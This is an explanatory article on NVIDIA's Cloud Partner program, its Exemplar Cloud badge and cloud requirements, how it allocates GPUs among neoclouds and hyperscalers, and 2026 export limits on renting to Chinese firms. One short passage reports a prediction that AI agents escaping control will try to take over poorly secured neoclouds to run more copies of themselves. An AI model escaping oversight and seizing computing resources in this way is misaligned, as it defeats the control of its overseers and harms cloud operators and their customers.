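# The NVIDIA Cloud Partner Program and the Allocation of GPUs to Neoclouds

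## What is the NVIDIA Cloud Partner program, and what must a partner meet?

The NVIDIA Cloud Partner program is the part of NVIDIA's partner network for companies that rent out computing power on NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers train and run most large AI models on GPUs, and NVIDIA is the leading supplier. Many AI developers rent GPUs instead of buying them. Some rent from hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Others rent from neoclouds, whose main business is renting out GPUs for AI work. CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius are among the best known neoclouds. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, counted 323 providers in September 2026, up from 209 in the previous major edition.

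Program membership is a broad category, and NVIDIA also grants partners levels, an invitation-only specialization and a performance badge. Since February 2026 it has also published a long technical document, the *Requirements for AI Clouds*, which binds partners only when they sell capacity to NVIDIA.

### Membership, levels and benefits

The NVIDIA Partner Network sorts companies into 14 types, including distributors, server makers, storage vendors and consultants. NVIDIA defines a cloud partner as a company whose primary business is hosted software and services, which it offers to end customers as a cloud or managed service using NVIDIA products. The definition sets no minimum number of GPUs and does not require partners to buy only from NVIDIA.

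Partners then take part in "competencies", product areas in which NVIDIA vouches for their expertise. The program has seven, including compute, networking and enterprise software. It also has three membership levels, though some partner types have only one. Registered is the entry level, Preferred partners work toward training, revenue and other goals in return for more benefits, and Elite partners have the closest relationship with NVIDIA. The cloud company Vultr announced in November 2023 that it had reached Elite level in the compute competency.

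NVIDIA does not publish the revenue goals, the number of trained staff it expects or the thresholds between levels. It is also unclear how companies join. According to a reply to one company in *How to Become an NPN Partner*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, partners need an invitation and cannot apply, but an older NVIDIA brochure invited readers to "join now" on its website. The forum reply is weak evidence, and the rule may differ by partner type, since the brochure said that benefits and requirements vary by type, level and competency.

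The published benefits are mostly those of an ordinary sales channel. Registered partners get sales and technical training and access to product, sales and marketing tools. The most detailed list is in an old brochure, for NVIDIA's 2020 fiscal year, which offered partners sales leads from NVIDIA's campaigns and events, bonuses for hitting sales milestones, discounts on demonstration units, loaned equipment and technical help before a sale (NVIDIA, 2019). Cloud partners also appear in a public directory on NVIDIA's website. The same site advertises free cloud credits for members of Inception and Connect, NVIDIA's programs for startups and software vendors. The cloud partners supply these credits at their own cost, but the credits also help them find customers.

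None of these lists includes chips, and it is unclear from the program's published terms whether a cloud's status in the program helps it get more of them.

### The Reference Platform specialization and the design behind it

In October 2024, NVIDIA announced another designation, Reference Platform NVIDIA Cloud Partner, for selected partners that run large clusters built in coordination with NVIDIA and follow a tested design. It is now one of the network's invitation-only specializations. Voltage Park, a neocloud, called itself one of the few partners in the world to hold it when it announced an expansion of 2,000 B200 GPUs. The company says NVIDIA validates every layer of the hardware that Voltage Park's customers use.

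The design is NVIDIA's reference architecture, a blueprint for a whole GPU data center. A cloud that follows it has fewer compatibility problems to solve, and NVIDIA's specialists can help install the cluster. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* describes the current version, which starts with the compute tray, a flat server that holds two general-purpose processors and four GPUs. The four GPUs have a total of 720 gigabytes of fast memory in the GB200 generation and 1,152 in the newer GB300. A full rack holds 18 trays, or 72 GPUs.

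Four separate networks join the machines:

- NVLink, NVIDIA's proprietary interconnect, links the 72 GPUs inside one rack. It is the fastest of the four, and it stops at the edge of the rack.
- The cluster interconnect carries traffic between GPUs in different racks, at 400 gigabits per second for each GPU in a GB200 system and 800 in a GB300. The cloud can choose either Ethernet or InfiniBand, a networking standard common in supercomputers.
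- The tenant access network connects the GPUs to storage and to the rest of the data center, always over Ethernet.
- The secure management network is a slow, separate Ethernet through which the operator configures and controls the machines.

The design needs so much networking because training a large model spreads the work over many servers, which constantly exchange data with one another and with storage. Storage is the least strictly specified part of the design. NVIDIA assumes a cluster of file storage and treats object storage, the kind clouds use for bulk data, as optional. Each cloud picks its own vendor or builds its own system.

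Up to 16 racks form a pod, which holds up to 1,152 GPUs. A data center can have up to 64 of these pods, or 73,728 GPUs, plus a core pod for control servers, storage and external firewalls.

NVIDIA's *NCP Software Reference Guide* describes three layers of management software that run on top of the hardware. The lowest layer provides physical servers or virtual machines. The middle layer provides managed Kubernetes, a hosted version of the open-source system that schedules software across a cluster. The top layer provides AI services that customers use directly. NVIDIA sells or gives away software for each layer, but partners don't have to use it. NVIDIA separately runs AI Cloud Ready, which tests other vendors' software stacks against the guide. Passing validates the software but does not confer partner status.

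Tenant isolation applies to all of these layers, because a cloud may rent neighboring machines to rival companies. The software guide leaves the method to the partner, but *Requirements for AI Clouds* (NVIDIA, 2026) is stricter about the result. No tenant may reach or observe another on any network, and the systems that control the cloud must be separate from the tenants. The small controllers that can restart or reconfigure a server must sit on a separate, restricted network. Between customers, the cloud must wipe each machine's drives and GPU memory and return its firmware to a known good state.

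On September 1, 2026, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity and that AI agents that escape control will try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. Nanos and colleagues reprinted his post in ClusterMAX 3.0 and connected it to their own probing of neoclouds' security.

### Exemplar Cloud status

A cloud can copy the reference design and still run slower than the reference system. NVIDIA's engineers routinely find partners' clusters running 8% to 12% behind it on the same model and workload. The cause is often several small configuration choices in the operating system, firmware or communication software, each of which reduces speed by a few percent. These losses multiply, so three settings that each slow the cluster by 3% leave 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 91%, of the intended speed.

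To qualify as an NVIDIA Exemplar Cloud, a cloud runs a public set of benchmark workloads on its own cluster, and NVIDIA compares the results with its targets for that hardware. The cluster must reach 95% of the target, and a typical partner cluster needs tuning to do so.

When NVIDIA launched Exemplar Cloud at the Computex trade show in May 2025, it promised to evaluate training, fine-tuning and inference (running finished models), along with resiliency, user access and security. The awards since then have been narrower. Lambda announced the status in October 2025 for training on H100 GPUs, and IREN (2026) announced it on June 29 for training on the B300. Chowdhury (2026) reported in July that Nscale had earned it for training on the GB300, and GMI Cloud (2026) followed in August. Each award covers one generation of hardware, so a cloud that earned it on the H100 has to earn it again on newer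 chips.

The tests are also small compared with the fleets they represent. Nscale ran each workload on 512 GPUs, the scale NVIDIA recommends, yet Chowdhury presents the result as validating performance across Nscale's production fleet, which is a generous reading. IREN describes its status as independently verified. The verification did come from outside IREN, but it came from NVIDIA, which sells the chips.

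A cloud can join the scheme without earning the status. Yotta, an Indian cloud, was the first in the Asia-Pacific region to join, in May 2025. About a year later, it was not among the six cloud partners that NVIDIA listed as having earned the status: CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda, Nebius, Vultr and the Malaysian company YTL.

Hyperscalers can also earn the Exemplar badge. Microsoft announced that Azure was the first cloud with Exemplar status on GB300-class systems, after an earlier award for the H100, and Oracle's *OCI Achieves NVIDIA Exemplar Cloud Validation* reports the status for Oracle's cloud. NVIDIA has no published rule that excludes hyperscalers from being cloud partners, but its documents treat them as a different group. The software guide lists cloud partners and "cloud service providers" as separate audiences, and says partners' services can compete with those of hyperscale providers.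 NVIDIA's list of six cloud partners with Exemplar status also omits Microsoft and Oracle. Most likely, hyperscalers can hold the performance badge without being cloud partners.

### The Requirements for AI Clouds

As of version 2.4 (September 1, 2026), NVIDIA's *Requirements for AI Clouds* applies to partners that deliver GPU capacity to NVIDIA, mainly for its DGX Cloud service. NVIDIA offers the same text to everyone else as a reference, so a partner that never rents to NVIDIA can ignore it and remain a partner. The first version, from February 2026, could be mistaken for a list of conditions for joining the program, because NVIDIA introduced it as "the standards and expectations" for cloud partners running GPU infrastructure. But that version already tied the service levels to offtake, meaning NVIDIA's own renting of capacity from a cloud.

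NVIDIA wants partners to deliver the required services as standard products open to all customers, not as special versions for NVIDIA. A cloud that improves its storage or incident handling to win NVIDIA's business should therefore end up selling the better service to other customers too.

The main numbers are these:

| Subject | Target | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Within 5% of NVIDIA's target | Per scalable unit, for example 512 GPUs |
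| Managed Kubernetes | 99.95% availability | The control interface must be healthy and able to accept, store and answer requests |
| Storage | 99.9% availability | Per petabyte per month; no request may stall for more than 60 seconds |
| Gravest incidents | Response in 15 minutes | A qualified person must take charge and start investigating; an automatic reply does not count |
| Confirmed security breach | Notice within 24 hours | 72 hours for less serious cases |
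| Metering of dedicated capacity | Accurate to 0.1% per month | 0.5% for shared capacity |

A cluster of 10,240 GPUs has 20 scalable units of 512 GPUs each, and NVIDIA wants every unit to reach 95% of the target. If 19 units hit the target exactly and the last reaches only 90%, the cluster averages 99.5%, but the last unit has still missed. The rule makes sense for training, where GPUs working on the same model wait for one another and a slow group can hold up the rest. However, NVIDIA writes that the target "should" be met on every unit, and the document's glossary reserves "shall" and "must" for mandatory requirements. The wording therefore doesn't make the rule mandatory, though a contract for a particular site can make it binding.

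The availability requirements allow managed Kubernetes only about 22 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month (0.05% of 43,200 minutes). If an engineer takes the full 15 minutes to respond to an outage, fewer than seven remain to fix it. Actual downtime can be longer because scheduled maintenance doesn't count, provided the cloud gives proper notice and finishes on time. By the same calculation, storage is allowed about 43 minutes.

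The 22 minutes apply to the Kubernetes control system, which manages the cluster. The document gives no general uptime figure for the GPU servers, and where NVIDIA names no target, the cloud provider proposes one. Server uptime may matter more than Kubernetes uptime to a customer with a long training run, because jobs already running can often continue while the control system is down, but not when their servers fail.

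NVIDIA aims to test everything in the document but admits that it cannot yet. The AI Cloud Ready suite checks functions for which it has automated tests, and the Exemplar benchmarks are the main check on speed. Many of the operating rules and service levels would take months of measurement or a real failure to verify, so partners assess themselves on these and a review follows. The evidence is therefore strongest for training speed and weaker for uptime and how quickly partners respond to failures.

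### Do NVIDIA's badges match independent ratings?

ClusterMAX offers a partial check, because SemiAnalysis rates many of the same companies by other means. Nanos and colleagues reviewed 77 providers for version 3.0. The research behind the ratings includes interviews with well over 200 users. In previous versions, SemiAnalysis scored clouds on ten criteria, including security, storage, reliability, monitoring and pricing, and rated each provider relative to its peers. The 2026 edition still has ten categories, with updated details.

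The results match NVIDIA's Exemplar badge only loosely, with seven holders spread across four tiers. CoreWeave and Nebius are the two named in the top tier, Platinum. Oracle is in Gold, Lambda, GMI Cloud and Microsoft's Azure are in Silver, and Crusoe is in Bronze. Only 19 providers earned a medal that year, including all seven, which suggests that the badge goes to serious operators but does little to rank them against each other.

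Crusoe was rated Gold in ClusterMAX 2.0, which SemiAnalysis published in November 2025, but fell two tiers in version 3.0 ten months later. NVIDIA's 2026 list still counted it among the Exemplar clouds. Stricter grading in version 3.0, which pushed many companies down to Bronze or lower, may explain part of the fall. The two results can also both be accurate, because Exemplar tests don't measure monitoring, support or price, and a cluster can be weak in those areas while training a model at 96% of NVIDIA's target speed.

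ClusterMAX has its own bias. Nanos and colleagues explain Nebius's rise to Platinum partly by its business decisions and its power to charge premium prices, which benefit investors more clearly than customers. "Partnerships" was one of the ten criteria in earlier versions, so a cloud's standing with NVIDIA may have counted toward its score, and the two systems may not be fully independent. The Exemplar result for the exact hardware a buyer plans to rent is still useful for choosing where to train a model, because it measures speed, which few buyers can test themselves before signing a contract.

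## How does NVIDIA decide which clouds get its GPUs?

NVIDIA has never published rules for how many chips each buyer gets, or when, while orders exceed supply. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says orders are filled roughly first come, first served, though a buyer whose data center isn't ready may have to wait. Press reports from late 2026 add conditions he didn't mention, about who a cloud's customers are and how much capacity each one needs. Both accounts may be true, because NVIDIA makes several choices before and after an order joins the queue.

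### From forecast to delivery

Huang gave his fullest public account of how NVIDIA allocates GPUs in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. NVIDIA first asks customers to forecast their needs, because chips and data centers take a long time to build and it has to reserve its own supplies well ahead. Patel put NVIDIA's purchase commitments to chip factories, memory makers and packaging firms at almost $100 billion. A forecast doesn't secure any chips, so the customer also has to place a purchase order (PO).

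The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then makes the processors and packages them with memory from SK Hynix, Micron or Samsung, and contract manufacturers assemble the racks. Many clouds buy finished servers from companies such as Dell and Supermicro, or go through a distributor, instead of ordering directly from NVIDIA. IREN, for example, agreed in November 2025 to buy GPUs and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion. In such cases, NVIDIA first divides chips among the sellers, and each seller then divides its share among the clouds. A cloud that ordered early can therefore still have to wait if its server maker is short of chips.

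Huang allows an exception to the queue at the last step, delivery. If a customer's data center isn't ready, or lacks some other component it needs to start up, NVIDIA "might decide to serve another customer first". He described this as a way to keep NVIDIA's own output moving.

NVIDIA can therefore choose between buyers when it decides which forecasts to believe, how many chips each server maker gets and whether a site is ready. It also has to decide how to fill very large orders. Suppose it can ship 100 racks a month, and one cloud orders 300 racks the day before another orders 50. If NVIDIA fills the orders strictly in sequence, the second cloud waits three months for its first rack. If it ships to both at once, the small order is completed much sooner and the large one slightly later. Either method could be called a fair queue, and Huang hasn't said which one NVIDIA uses.

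### NVIDIA's promises of fairness

In February 2024, an analyst on an earnings call asked how NVIDIA allocated its chips. "We allocate fairly," Huang replied, adding that the company tries "to avoid allocating unnecessarily". Fortune pointed out that he needed customers to believe him because buyers who suspect favoritism may order more than they need or turn to rivals such as AMD.

Huang didn't define fairness on the call. He came closest when he asked why NVIDIA would allocate something when the data center isn't ready, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. He also said that cloud providers know NVIDIA's product plans and, as far as possible, when their own supply will arrive and how much they will get. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's GPU boom continues, projects Q1 revenue of $24 billion* reports that NVIDIA's finance chief,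 Colette Kress, called allocation a moving process. Even in 2024, then, a cloud's allocation depended partly on how quickly it could start using the chips.

By July 2025 Huang had shortened his advice to "Place a PO." He repeated the point to Patel in April 2026, when he called the order of priority "first in, first out". Accounts of NVIDIA's policy often use the phrase "first-come, first-served", which comes from Liang's paraphrase of that interview in *Nvidia says GPU allocation follows first-come, first-served principle, not highest bidder*. The phrase is not a second statement by NVIDIA, and it leaves out the exception for data centers that aren't ready.

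Patel also asked why NVIDIA doesn't sell to the highest bidder. Huang said it never does, because customers should be able to rely on a quoted price even if demand goes "through the roof". This policy is one reason allocation matters so much. Raising prices in a shortage would reduce demand and leave less need for rationing. NVIDIA says it holds its prices, so it has to ration by time, readiness or its own judgment.

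Huang rejected the idea that personal appeals help. He told Patel that the Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison and Elon Musk never begged him for GPUs over dinner, and blamed an article for the story. Ellison had told the story himself to financial analysts in September 2024, though he may have been joking. A dinner is poor evidence of how NVIDIA treats orders, and NVIDIA doesn't publish the order and delivery dates that would be better evidence.

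### Customer lists and late data centers

In late November 2026, the technology news outlet The Information reported that neoclouds now face stricter terms. According to a summary of that report, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), a neocloud must give NVIDIA a list of its customers and the capacity each one needs before NVIDIA allocates any chips. The reported terms also let NVIDIA reclaim chips if the data center they were meant for falls behind schedule. NVIDIA declined to comment and has published no such rules. The exact terms are uncertain because Faisal's summary is second-hand.

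One way NVIDIA could use the customer list is to find double counting. Suppose an AI company wants 10,000 GPUs and asks three neoclouds for offers. If each orders that many in the hope of winning the contract, NVIDIA receives orders for 30,000 GPUs when the real demand is for 10,000. It could spot the overlap by comparing customer names and quantities. This would matter more if supply caught up with demand. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* connects Huang's close watch over allocation with growing questions about a possible glut of AI chips in 2027.

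The other purpose is export control. Since November 19, 2026, US rules have limited how much computing power a data center abroad can supply to Chinese companies without a license. To apply such a limit, a chip seller has to know who a cloud's customers are and how much each one rents, and NVIDIA reportedly asks for this information. Faisal also links the new checks to the export rule. Both purposes are compatible with "first in, first out" if NVIDIA uses the lists only to check that an order is real and legal. If it also moves a cloud up the queue because it likes the cloud's customers, Huang's description is inaccurate. The reporting doesn't show which of these NVIDIA does.

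The word "reclaim" is also ambiguous. It may mean that NVIDIA reassigns chips it has not yet shipped, or that it takes back hardware a cloud has already received. Taking back hardware would be a much stronger power, and it would matter to lenders because neoclouds often borrow against their GPUs. The first reading seems more likely, since it requires no unusual contract and is close to what Huang described in April.

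In August 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* had already reported that NVIDIA told some clouds in its AI Compute Partnership, under which it supports their financing, to rent only to customers it approved. NVIDIA denied pausing the program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. The condition reported in August came with financial support from NVIDIA, whereas the one in November reportedly applies to neoclouds that only want chips.

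### Does partner status bring priority?

NVIDIA's program pages do not list earlier access to chips as a benefit for cloud partners. Partners' own announcements give only limited support to the common claim that they get chips before other buyers.

IREN announced in August 2025 that it had become a Preferred Partner, the program's middle level, and it was also buying thousands more GPUs that month. The level has revenue goals, so companies that buy a lot of NVIDIA hardware are more likely to reach it. Partners with higher status would therefore tend to have more GPUs even if the status didn't help them get any.

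CoreWeave has the best record of early delivery. It announced in February 2025 that it was the first cloud to make NVIDIA's GB200 systems generally available, and in July 2025 that it was the first to deploy the GB300. Nebius announced in January 2026 that it would be among the first to offer the next generation, Vera Rubin, from the second half of that year. These companies get new chips early, but they are also large, experienced buyers that can get a data center running quickly. By Huang's account, that alone would help them.

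When NVIDIA presented Vera Rubin in January 2026, it named eight clouds that would be among the first to deploy it. Four were neoclouds that NVIDIA calls cloud partners: CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale. The others were Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A cloud can therefore get early access without being a cloud partner, and most cloud partners weren't on the list.

A company that has received GPUs early may also have no contractual right to early delivery. A supply agreement that granted this right would normally specify a reserved quantity, a delivery date and a remedy if NVIDIA missed the date. Without such terms, the company depends on NVIDIA choosing to deliver early again. The announcements by IREN, CoreWeave and Nebius describe status, deliveries and plans, but don't set out such a right.

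NVIDIA came closest to making a commitment in January 2026, when it invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and the two companies announced that CoreWeave would adopt several generations of NVIDIA's products early. The announcement goes further than a past record because it covers future products, but it was part of an investment deal and had no stated connection to CoreWeave's level in the partner program.

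Partner status may matter more as a condition for buying GPUs at all. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that computing providers in Southeast Asia must register with Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's GPU-tracking system, to become official cloud partners. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the requirement is meant to give NVIDIA another way to locate its chips, as smugglers in the region move restricted hardware into China.

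A weaker source, the hosting company HostZealot's blog post *Nvidia Halves Its List of Authorized Buyers in Asia to Combat Smuggling*, cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that NVIDIA cut its list of trusted buyers in Asia by more than half and made neoclouds go through stricter vetting to return. If the report is right, a young Asian cloud may need NVIDIA's approval before it can order chips, though approval wouldn't put it ahead of other approved buyers.

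### Limits on renting to Chinese companies

The United States has restricted sales of NVIDIA's most advanced chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from clouds in other countries, and many did so to train their models. In November 2026, NVIDIA, the US government and companies that sell NVIDIA's chips each moved to limit this practice in a different way, though some of these moves were reported rather than officially announced.

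The *Financial Times* reported on November 3 that NVIDIA had told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. According to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), five people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that NVIDIA's sales force and regional teams passed on the requirement verbally, and that it applied only to new contracts. *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian summary of the same report, adds that the limit covers all NVIDIA customers, not just data centers in Asia.

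NVIDIA neither confirmed nor denied the limit when the news agency AFP asked about it. Some later articles present it as something NVIDIA has said publicly, but the evidence is still the newspaper's unnamed sources. What NVIDIA measures is also unclear. The first report refers to a share of "services", which could mean revenue, while later ones refer to a share of GPUs. A cloud that charges Chinese customers higher prices could meet a limit on GPUs but exceed the same limit on revenue.

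The government set its limit in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security that took effect on November 19. The rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data center will give Chinese companies access to a "significant volume of computing power". It counts a company as Chinese if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, and it treats companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo the same way. The bureau will review applications case by case. Recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use, are exempt.

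The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. A data center that later starts serving Chinese companies on this scale needs a license too. One already doing so has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". A cloud that fails to get one could therefore lose its future chip supply. Chip exporters and data centers must also investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them.

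The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million points of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. About 760 H100s reach the threshold. The newer B200 scores about 36,000, so about 330 are enough, which is fewer than five full racks.

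The threshold applies to a single data center or to a group of linked ones that share work, so a cloud can't avoid it by spreading a Chinese customer's GPUs over several connected sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

A second part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever rents them. The bureau sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. CoreWeave could therefore build in Malaysia without this license, but Nebius, headquartered in Amsterdam, would need one. The exemption doesn't cover the separate limit on serving Chinese companies.

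A week after the rule took effect, CNBC reported that some sellers of NVIDIA's chips had gone further than either NVIDIA or the government. According to two people familiar with the matter, they had told neoclouds they would not supply GPUs if the clouds rented any of the capacity to Chinese companies. NVIDIA did not immediately respond to CNBC (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). Sellers have reason to be cautious, because a complete ban is easier to check than a threshold and a seller that misjudges a cloud's customers may break the law.

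The three limits differ greatly for a cloud with 10,000 B200s in one data center:

| Limit | GPUs it could rent to Chinese companies | Form |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's reported limit | 4,900, if NVIDIA counts GPUs | Verbal, for new contracts |
| Commerce Department rule | About 330 without a license | Published regulation |
| Sellers' reported condition | None | Messages from sellers to neoclouds |

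For a cloud this size, the government's rule makes NVIDIA's limit almost irrelevant unless the cloud gets a license, but NVIDIA's limit can still affect a small cloud. A cloud with 400 B200s that rents 240 of them to Chinese companies stays under the government's threshold but exceeds NVIDIA's, because it is renting them 60% of its GPUs. If its server maker follows the stricter policy, the cloud can't get more chips from that supplier while it has any Chinese customers.

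These limits have also created a supply of GPUs outside NVIDIA's queue. Stan reports that thousands of B300s have gone up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them originally intended for data centers serving Chinese companies. Rental prices for the B300 fell about 7% in a month. A neocloud with cash and a finished data center may be able to buy GPUs from another cloud's canceled project instead of waiting for NVIDIA.

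## Does NVIDIA favor smaller clouds over hyperscalers?

NVIDIA has a good reason to want large customers other than hyperscalers, and it gives some neoclouds financial help that hyperscalers don't need. It is much harder to tell whether neoclouds also get chips that would otherwise have gone to hyperscalers, because NVIDIA publishes its sales to broad customer groups but not how much those groups ordered.

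### The claim and the motive behind it

The claim that NVIDIA favors smaller clouds goes back to the GPU shortage of 2023, when NVIDIA invested in CoreWeave, then a little-known company that became one of the first clouds to offer the H100. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, a recent version of the argument, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) writes that NVIDIA's hardest strategic problem is choosing which customer to supply. Hyperscalers spend about $60 billion a quarter on its hardware while designing chips to replace it. Neoclouds design no chips, so the more they buy, the less NVIDIA loses if a hyperscaler switches to its own chips.

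NVIDIA makes part of this argument itself. On the August 2026 earnings call, transcribed in FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress described a massive market beyond the hyperscalers, made up of "customers with no interest in designing their own custom silicon". She expected sales outside the hyperscalers to make up roughly half of the data-center business. She also called NVIDIA "a neutral partner to every sovereign and neocloud", which promises neutrality among neoclouds but not between them and hyperscalers.

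The consulting firm McKinsey takes the opposite view, that hyperscalers secured most of the advanced chips. Some of NVIDIA's largest deals fit that view. On the same August call, Kress announced that Amazon's cloud would deploy 2 million more GPUs over eight quarters, an average of 250,000 a quarter. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of an NVIDIA filing, lists both smaller clouds (CoreWeave and Nebius) and hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft and Oracle) as recipients of the first Vera Rubin systems.

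### How NVIDIA's sales divide

NVIDIA splits its data-center revenue into "hyperscale" and a second group for AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises. The table combines NVIDIA's quarterly series with the latest figures from secwatch.observer.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscale | All others | Others' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | 52% |
| July 2025 | $24.2 billion | $16.9 billion | 41% |
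| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 31% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 43% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

Tunguz describes the July 2026 share as a peak, but the share was higher in early 2024. It then fell to 31% by late 2025, which would be unexpected if NVIDIA had been steadily shifting supply away from hyperscalers. The recovery in 2026 fits such a shift better, since sales to the others almost tripled in a year while hyperscale sales rose 71%.

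In August, Kress said NVIDIA expected customers outside hyperscale to provide most of the next quarter's growth, with hyperscale growth picking up later as the supply of Vera Rubin increased. Instead, hyperscale sales rose by $11.4 billion in that quarter, the latest reported, and all other data-center sales rose by $7.2 billion. If NVIDIA had planned to send most of its extra supply to neoclouds that quarter, it didn't do so.

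These shares also depend heavily on how NVIDIA classifies revenue. NVIDIA earlier reported hyperscale revenue of $37.9 billion for the April 2026 quarter. After it reclassified some revenue that summer, the figure rose to $43.1 billion, and the other group's share fell from 50% to 43%, although no sales had changed. That seven-point drop is much larger than the one-point dip in October that Tunguz points to.

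The second group is also much broader than neoclouds. Over the year to July 2026, NVIDIA made about $15 billion from systems that car, finance, manufacturing and health care companies run on their own premises. Neoclouds also rent some of the computing power they buy to hyperscalers. Kress named hyperscalers renting extra capacity as one reason for the group's growth. If a neocloud buys 10,000 GPUs and rents them all to Microsoft, NVIDIA counts the sale outside hyperscale even though a hyperscaler uses the chips.

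Customer concentration is high on any of these definitions. Hyperscalers, a handful of companies, accounted for 52% of NVIDIA's total revenue in the October 2026 quarter. In its filing for the July 2025 quarter, NVIDIA listed two direct customers that made up 23% and 16% of revenue. But direct customers can be server makers or distributors, so these percentages don't show which clouds received the GPUs.

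### Why shares can't settle the question

Suppose NVIDIA has 100 chips to sell, and hyperscalers order 120 while neoclouds order 30. If NVIDIA fills the neoclouds' whole order, the hyperscalers get the remaining 70 chips. That is only 58% of what they ordered, even though their 70% share of the supply makes them look like the favored group.

If NVIDIA treated both groups equally, it would fill two thirds of each order, giving hyperscalers 80 chips and neoclouds 20. The favoritism in the example therefore amounts to 10 chips, which the sales figures alone don't show.

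It is just as easy to mistake a rise in the neoclouds' share of sales for favoritism. Suppose the neoclouds double their order to 60 chips and NVIDIA again fills the same fraction of every order, now 56%. They receive 33 chips instead of 20, and their share of sales rises by 13 points. The growth in 2026 could have happened this way. Kress expected neoclouds' installed capacity to rise from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts a year later, so their orders were probably growing fast.

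In August 2026, Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to business doubling in the following fiscal year, but that limited supply would hold growth to about 70%. If "doubling" refers to revenue, NVIDIA expected to meet about 85% of total forecast demand. It has not published this figure for each group of customers, so the shortfall can't be compared between hyperscalers and smaller clouds.

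### How the AI Compute Partnership works

There is stronger evidence that NVIDIA favors smaller clouds in financing than in chip allocation. In July 2026, NVIDIA announced a revenue-sharing and credit-support model for AI clouds, which the press calls the AI Compute Partnership. It addresses a financing problem that hyperscalers don't have. A neocloud usually has to borrow to build a data center, and lenders typically want one reliable customer to commit to the whole site for years. But startups want flexible amounts of computing power for shorter periods, and even when they sign long contracts, lenders may doubt that the startups will survive long enough to pay.

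NVIDIA's support works as follows:

1. The cloud plans a data center with NVIDIA hardware, and NVIDIA makes a "take-or-pay" commitment on part of the capacity. It has to pay for that part even if nobody uses it.
2. The commitment guarantees the cloud a minimum revenue. Independent lenders can lend against it, and NVIDIA makes no loan itself.
3. The cloud rents the capacity to its own customers. If it can't find enough of them, NVIDIA rents the unsold part it has committed to.
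4. If the cloud earns more than the minimum, NVIDIA takes a share of the excess, on top of what it earned by selling the hardware.

NVIDIA hasn't published the percentages, so the numbers in this example are invented. A cloud has a guaranteed minimum of $60 million a year, and NVIDIA takes 20% of anything above it. In a good year, the cloud collects $90 million in rent, pays NVIDIA $6 million and keeps $84 million. In a bad year, it collects $40 million, and NVIDIA pays the remaining $20 million for unsold capacity. The cloud gives up some of its profit in exchange for a guarantee that allows it to borrow.

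The risk for NVIDIA is that a fall in demand for computing power would leave many clouds with unsold capacity at the same time, and NVIDIA would have to pay for it just as its own chip sales were falling.

The first two clouds to use the model were Sharon AI, which plans to deploy up to 40,000 GB300 GPUs, and Firmus, an Australian company building a campus in Batam, Indonesia, for up to 170,000 GPUs. Together they would take up to 210,000, fewer than Amazon is due to deploy in an average quarter under its August deal. NVIDIA's support hasn't removed every obstacle for Firmus, which gave up a planned stock market listing in October 2026. Under the November export rule, advanced chips shipped to its Indonesian site also need a US license.

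NVIDIA's announcement doesn't mention priority for chips, but the support can still help a neocloud get them without moving it up the queue. Jensen Huang says a cloud needs a purchase order and a finished data center to get its GPUs. A neocloud that can't borrow has neither, while a hyperscaler can pay for both itself.

### How much NVIDIA has at risk

In October 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compared NVIDIA to a central bank for companies that expand its market beyond the tech giants. Dina (2026), in *Huang*, summarizes the calculation behind the $170 billion figure, which is based on NVIDIA's filings up to the July quarter. Up to $164.5 billion is backing for new data centers, including guarantees of some tenants' leases and commitments to buy computing power. More than $7 billion is direct investment in AI clouds, including money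 NVIDIA has committed but not yet paid.

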